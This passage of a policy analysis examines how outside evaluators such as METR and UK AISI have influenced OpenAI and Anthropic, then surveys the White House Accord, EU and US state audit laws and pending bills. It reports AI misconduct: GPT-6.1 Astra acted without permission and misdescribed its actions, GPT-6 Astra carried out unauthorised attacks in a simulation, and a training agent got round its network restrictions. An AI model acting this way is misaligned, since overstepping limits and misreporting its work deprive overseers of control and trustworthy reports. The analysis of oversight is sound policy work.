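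OpenAI published its responses in the model card, the document that accompanied the model. The card lists ten changes and three refusals, covering the advice of all its outside reviewers. OpenAI was clearly right to refuse one reviewer's suggestion to drop the ProtocolQA test from the criteria. The reviewer argued that the test captures only part of the risk, but OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same warning. However, OpenAI declined eight recommendations from METR alone, so it has apparently not published its reasons for most of the refusals, although it gave them to METR.

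Outsiders almost certainly caused these changes, because OpenAI itself linked them to the recommendations. It made them before releasing the model in August 2025, probably within a few weeks of receiving the advice. The changes improved the evidence behind a decision that OpenAI had kept for itself.

### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest likelihood they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

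METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In Anthropic's employee survey, someone who put the chance of the relevant level of ability at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it would use their answers to rule this level of ability in or out, and METR thought the survey's framing might make them somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled it out. METR agreed with the conclusion but relied substantially on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field during months of public use.

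METR also found a clear error in Anthropic's statement that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five employees had first given an answer higher than "unlikely", and Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant before it wrote the statement. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March. By 27 April, METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey, and it wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. It published both versions on 8 May, before the corrected report appeared. The expected revision removed two of METR's nine objections, one significant and one minor, and left the other seven, including the complaint about the 50% answer.

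Outside pressure is the best explanation for the correction, because Anthropic already knew about the missing answer but had reported a unanimous result, and the change closely matched METR's objection. Anthropic took about a month to agree to correct one sentence, and it left the argument much as it was. The review came too late to affect the release, since customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months.

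Anthropic had made a similar revision earlier in the year. METR reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, then received a changed version on 3 March and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

METR's other advice may have had a slower effect. In May it recommended that Anthropic report early signs of faster progress, such as improvements in the efficiency of its algorithms. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, discussed such signs. But Anthropic was already monitoring them internally when METR made the suggestion, so it may have planned to report them anyway.

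### Anthropic's threshold in November

Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

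METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed this threshold. Anthropic's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission before its share sale show how its position changed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
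| 5 November | METR publishes its finding |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and says it does not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

The last three dates alone don't show that METR's report changed Anthropic's mind within five days, because Anthropic had told investors three days before METR published that it might soon meet the threshold. METR could still have influenced Anthropic privately, since METR's team had worked with Anthropic until 29 October and Anthropic read the full report to redact it.

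The share sale provides another explanation. Investors may sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, and SEC staff may ask for changes. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, which mainly examines gaps in the financial figures, notes that companies often revise filings after such requests, although some changes reflect new developments or management's own choices.

Anthropic's own data and its duties to investors probably mattered more than METR's publication. METR judged models that existed in July, while Anthropic based its decision on models it had yet to build. METR's finding was also tentative. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, however, wrote that by her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared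 to have crossed it already.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to watch for threats from insiders, including its own models. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November filing it wrote only that it was evaluating the implications. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

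When Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, he also said that Anthropic would announce new safety and security measures within weeks, according to ETV Bharat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily. But he had already called for a slower pace in September, while METR was still working on its assessment, so the essay is poor evidence that METR persuaded him.

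The releases went ahead four days after METR's report. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason not to hold them back. The day after the releases, it set a price range for an IPO that could raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and its selling shareholders, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

### OpenAI's pause in August

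OpenAI made the two most disruptive decisions in the five cases. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run of this training on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said in its newsletter that its research had shown future models might be able to do increasingly powerful cybersecurity work, so it was slowing down to strengthen its safeguards. It wanted better monitoring, more secure training environments and protections that applied earlier in training.

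The newsletter does not credit any outside evaluator. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, so they had no basis for recommending a pause. The attack probably mattered much more. It had exposed the weaknesses that OpenAI now wanted to fix, and the victim was another company, so OpenAI could not treat it as a private matter. OpenAI made its own decision under pressure from a public failure, without waiting for an evaluator's report.

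It is also unclear how long the hold lasted. By November OpenAI had agreed to let METR study misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run. If that was the run it had postponed in August, the hold delayed the run by at most three months.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Astra sometimes acted without asking permission, and in some tests it described its actions inaccurately. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

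OpenAI attributed its decision to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to internal tests, but UK AISI had already found a related fault in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation, that model was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway. The institute's finding may have made OpenAI's staff look harder for this behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra, but no public evidence establishes that.

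OpenAI was under other pressure too. On 20 September an agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September, three days before it shelved Astra, which was a different model. It had just promised to let in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman was about to sign the White House Accord. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve Astra, since customers won't trust an agent that misreports its own work.

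OpenAI still made a real sacrifice by giving up a launch shortly before its annual developer conference, but it abandoned only one version. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model. Zvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November. Customers therefore faced a delay of a month or two.

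### What outsiders have and have not achieved

The table separates effects that followed an outside evaluator's finding from those with other causes.

| Effect | After an outside evaluator's finding | After something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed | Safeguards that CAISI and UK AISI defeated; faults in the tests of gpt-oss | Routine internal work |
| Document corrected | Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6; possibly its November filing | Requests from regulators |
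| Release delayed | No documented case | Restrictions by the US government in June 2026; OpenAI's pause in August |
| Plan abandoned | No documented case | GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests; ChatGPT's adult mode, after objections from staff, investors and apparently advisers |

The documented influence of evaluators is therefore limited to the two effects that burden developers least. The two gaps in the table are partly due to what evaluators have found. METR lists ten reviews, evaluations and red-teaming exercises about OpenAI or Anthropic between October 2025 and early November 2026, and neither company appears to have publicly linked a delayed release to any of them. But METR usually agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, and a developer that releases a model after such a finding is not ignoring it. Nobody outside a developer has yet publicly concluded that a specific frontier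 model was too dangerous to release and then waited to see what the company did, so we can't tell from the record whether a developer would hold a model back in response.

### Why influence is hard to see

Some successful pressure never becomes public. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR drafts of its first report on sabotage risk, and METR (2025) followed up on the arguments in them before the final version came out. If Anthropic dropped a weak claim at that stage, readers of the published report would not know that the review had changed anything.

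In a post on gpt-oss, METR compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to explain how the company had responded to one recommendation. METR removed the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which had to approve the post and regards drafts as confidential. A company may have good reasons to keep drafts private, but comparing them is often the only way to show that a reviewer made a difference.

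An evaluator can also influence a developer before it finds anything. A developer that expects an outsider to read its safety argument may test more thoroughly, or quietly decide not to propose a risky release. In Gujarat, researchers could detect changes in the plants' behaviour because half the plants remained under the old rules. AI has no such comparison group, and the few frontier developers differ in too many ways to be compared with one another like this.

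The public record also depends heavily on what companies choose to announce. Developers readily describe flaws they have fixed, but they have less reason to announce that they refused an evaluator's request for a delay. When a company holds back a model, it may prefer to credit its own high standards. Zvi makes a similar point about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that the company sometimes has its hand forced, for better or worse, in ways that aren't obvious. Evaluators have a reason to claim influence, because donors like to see it, but an evaluator that boasts of having changed a company's decision may find it harder to get access next time.

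Outsiders can usually only check whether the finding came before the decision, whether the change closely matches the finding, and whether something else would explain the change equally well. By these tests, the correction to Anthropic's survey result is a strong case of outside influence. Anthropic's November filing is a weak one, because the company had begun to shift before METR published and had legal reasons to speak up. The shelving of Astra can't count as an evaluator's success without evidence that OpenAI was responding to an evaluator.

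Developers could make the evidence much better with little effort. Before an evaluator reports its findings, the developer could give it a sealed record of the planned release date and safeguards, which the evaluator would publish after the release. Anyone could then see whether the plan had changed. The developer should also publish a dated response to each finding, as OpenAI partly did for gpt-oss, because a changed date alone would not explain why the plan changed. A company might cheat by recording an early date it never expected to meet, so that an ordinary delay looked like caution. An embedded evaluator could catch this by comparing the sealed date with the one sales staff were giving customers.

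## What pledges and laws require

No developer has to give an evaluator a sealed release plan, and much of what developers have agreed with outsiders is also voluntary. A commitment's strength depends on who can enforce it and what the developer loses by breaking it. For example, Larkfield, the fictional developer, might say that a biosecurity group will have eight weeks with its next model, then allow only two.

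| Form of the commitment | Who can act | What Larkfield risks |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Nobody directly | Bad publicity, or an investigation if the statement misled customers or investors |
| Contract with the group | The group | A lawsuit, or the group's departure |
| Legal duty | A regulator or attorney general | A fine, or an order to put things right |

Promises do carry some legal risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and state attorneys general are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. Larkfield would face more legal risk if it had advertised eight weeks of testing to customers than if it had only run out of time.

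A contract gives an evaluator the right to sue, but suing would rarely be worthwhile. METR, for example, takes no fee from developers, so it could claim little lost income, and a lawsuit would probably end the access it depends on. A public official enforces a legal duty, so enforcement doesn't depend on the evaluator's willingness to sue, though a small fine may make the duty cheap to break.

### The White House Accord

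On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the six were Elon Musk of xAI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

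The leaders committed their companies to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
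4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, but the company decides what is intended. If it designed its monitoring to read one conversation in a thousand, and the monitoring did so, the auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended. The Accord also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. In 2023, O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted a similar gap in that year's pledges to the Biden White House.

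The Accord contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies were "going to be policing each other", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mutual policing seems unlikely to work, because Google can't see Meta's internal controls and a company that publicly attacked a rival's audit would invite questions about its own.

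### The December deadlines

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

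These dates are an improvement, because anyone can now tell when a company is late. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that hired an auditor on 31 December and received its report in 2029 would have kept its word. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the standards they audit against are ready, and the companies write those standards themselves. None of the four layers includes a promise to publish the auditors' findings.

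Anthropic and OpenAI may already meet the deadline for having an auditor, since both have outside evaluators working inside the company. The deadline probably matters more for the other signatories. Each company could show that it is serious by publishing the auditor's name, fee, brief and reporting date, which would reveal no trade secrets. Without these details, the public will struggle to tell whether an audit is thorough or the company has only signed a contract.

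Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission is a vice chair of the task force, so the companies made their December promises partly to an official who could investigate misleading ones. That may give the dates slightly more force than the 2023 pledges had, although Ferguson works for a president who favours self-policing.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The code of practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under the code, a developer has to run its own tests and also bring in independent evaluators, unless the new model is no riskier than a similar one with an established safety record or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable.

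The developer runs the search for evaluators. The code's main criteria are expertise and the ability to protect confidential information, and it leaves payment for the two sides to settle. It would therefore do little to stop a developer from choosing a competent evaluator that was also friendly to it. The developer sends the full report on the model to the European AI Office, and publishes a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

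Europe's rules are strongest on enforcement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict its sale in Europe. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way. Ignoring the code therefore carries a legal risk that ignoring the Accord does not.

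### What American states demand

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models by having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows this approach. According to the office of the Governor of California (2025), the law also lets companies and the public report serious incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and creates a civil penalty that the attorney general enforces. Developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

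SB 53 helps partnerships in one way, by letting the state enforce voluntary promises that a developer writes into its own framework. Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026) reports that a large developer may face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow that framework. An evaluator negotiating with a Californian company should therefore ask it to include a commitment to outside testing of every major model before release. But a cautious lawyer will advise the company to put as little as possible in the framework.

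New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November that it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, compared with a maximum of at least 3% in Europe.

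Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits will add less if developers can shop around for lenient auditors.

| Measure | Starts | Must an outsider assess the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Promised, with no legal duty |
| EU code of practice | In use; fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, for the most powerful models, with two exceptions |
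| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No, but the developer must disclose any use of evaluators |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yes, every year |

### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws that made it the first state to regulate who may audit AI. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). A verifier may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but no part of the payment may depend on the result. It must not depend on the company for its operations or management. The state can suspend or remove a verifier for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor security.

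The payment rule would cover a bribe but not a verifier's hope of being hired again. Under the publication rule, each verifier must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding. It may redact trade secrets and security information if it describes and justifies the redactions, and it must keep the full version for five years. These are good rules, but the law does not require the verifier to publish its findings about a developer.

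California's AB 1405 requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 December 2027. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors can't take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. On the face of it, Accenture would struggle to qualify to carry out such an audit of Anthropic while the two run a joint sales business.

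But neither law requires developers to commission an audit. SB 813 instead offers an incentive. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That could encourage careful companies to commission audits, but a developer might also get credit for an audit that went badly, or avoid a thorough one because the injured party could obtain the report. Nobody will know which effect is stronger until a court rules.

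### The plan to make audits compulsory

Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up their implementation. In the same order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), he asked whether the state should require large developers to accept on-site auditors. The officials, advised by four outside experts, published their answer in November.

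Proposals in California would have the state set baseline safety standards and licensed verifiers check models throughout training, development and use. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would also consider assigning auditors itself instead of having companies hire them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers.

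State officials could also order an immediate shutdown if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, and the developer could then challenge the order in court. This threshold is rightly high, so officials could seldom use the power in response to an ordinary bad audit. If a verifier found that a classifier missed a third of dangerous requests, any consequence would have to come from the baseline standards, which do not exist yet.

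The plan comes closer to passing the five tests than any arrangement now in force. The state might choose the auditor, regulators would see all the evidence, and a bad result could stop a model. Payment is the least developed part of the plan. CalMatters reports that the experts suggest a surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing programme. If audits stay optional, the surcharge would make them slightly less attractive to companies.

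None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January and is widely expected to run for president, so he has reasons to propose something bolder than the White House. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

### The bills in Congress

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

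The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override state laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues for fixing the draft.

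In early December, Transformer compared the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would assess developers | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent auditors, in the July version | No binding federal safety standards |
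| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government, before release | Advanced models would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Developers would be liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI draft would do the most to settle who picks and pays the evaluator, because government staff would do the evaluations. But it has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so mid-2028 at the earliest.

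Governments could assess frontier models themselves instead of relying on private auditors. In comments on one proposed framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a requirement to test models before release can be enforced only as far as CAISI's staffing allows. CAISI's $10 million budget makes staffing a serious obstacle.

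### The argument over compulsion

Trump prefers self-policing, and Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The strongest argument for this approach is speed, since the companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing, while the first compulsory annual audits in Illinois are more than a year away. Voluntary deals have also gone further than the laws, as no American statute yet gives an outsider anything like METR's access at Anthropic.

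Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which wants governments to license evaluators, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation. He wants competing private verifiers that the government can hold to account for real-world results. His objection to detailed rules is compatible with requiring every large developer to use a verifier.

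Critics of voluntary pledges say that a company can simply stop following them. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom accuses Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reported that Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI asked Congress in June to make the government's voluntary model reviews mandatory.

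Laws have an advantage over pledges on coverage. A pledge does not reach companies that decline to sign, and a careful signatory loses time and money to a careless rival. Even Anthropic won't commit alone to the stricter measures it recommends. The Accord's signatories also promised to meet regularly to set voluntary standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development. Companies face much less antitrust risk when each is obeying the same law.

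Speed is also a weaker reason to prefer the Accord to legislation than it seems. Wiblin, who wants California to act, thinks AI could begin to take over its own development as early as next summer and that rules need to be in place within nine months. If he is roughly right, audits that start in 2028 would be too late, but so would an Accord audit with no finishing date. An emergency law could set a much earlier date.

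Officials can use compulsory powers to punish a company, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed, so a power to stop a model needs published criteria and quick access to a judge. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has suggested a middle course in which auditors report to company boards while the government can check compliance and take enforcement action. He said the government would not just take the companies' word that they had done the work. His proposal would improve on the Accord if the government, as well as the boards, saw the auditors' reports.

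Both sides should take a warning from Gujarat, where audits were compulsory but many were false until the audited firms stopped choosing their auditors. A law should therefore require the few things a developer has most reason to resist: an audit by a set date, an auditor the developer didn't choose, and a consequence for a bad result. It can leave the test methods to evaluators, who will need to change them often. Because so few evaluators are available, lawmakers would do best to start with the few largest developers and pay government institutes to share the work.
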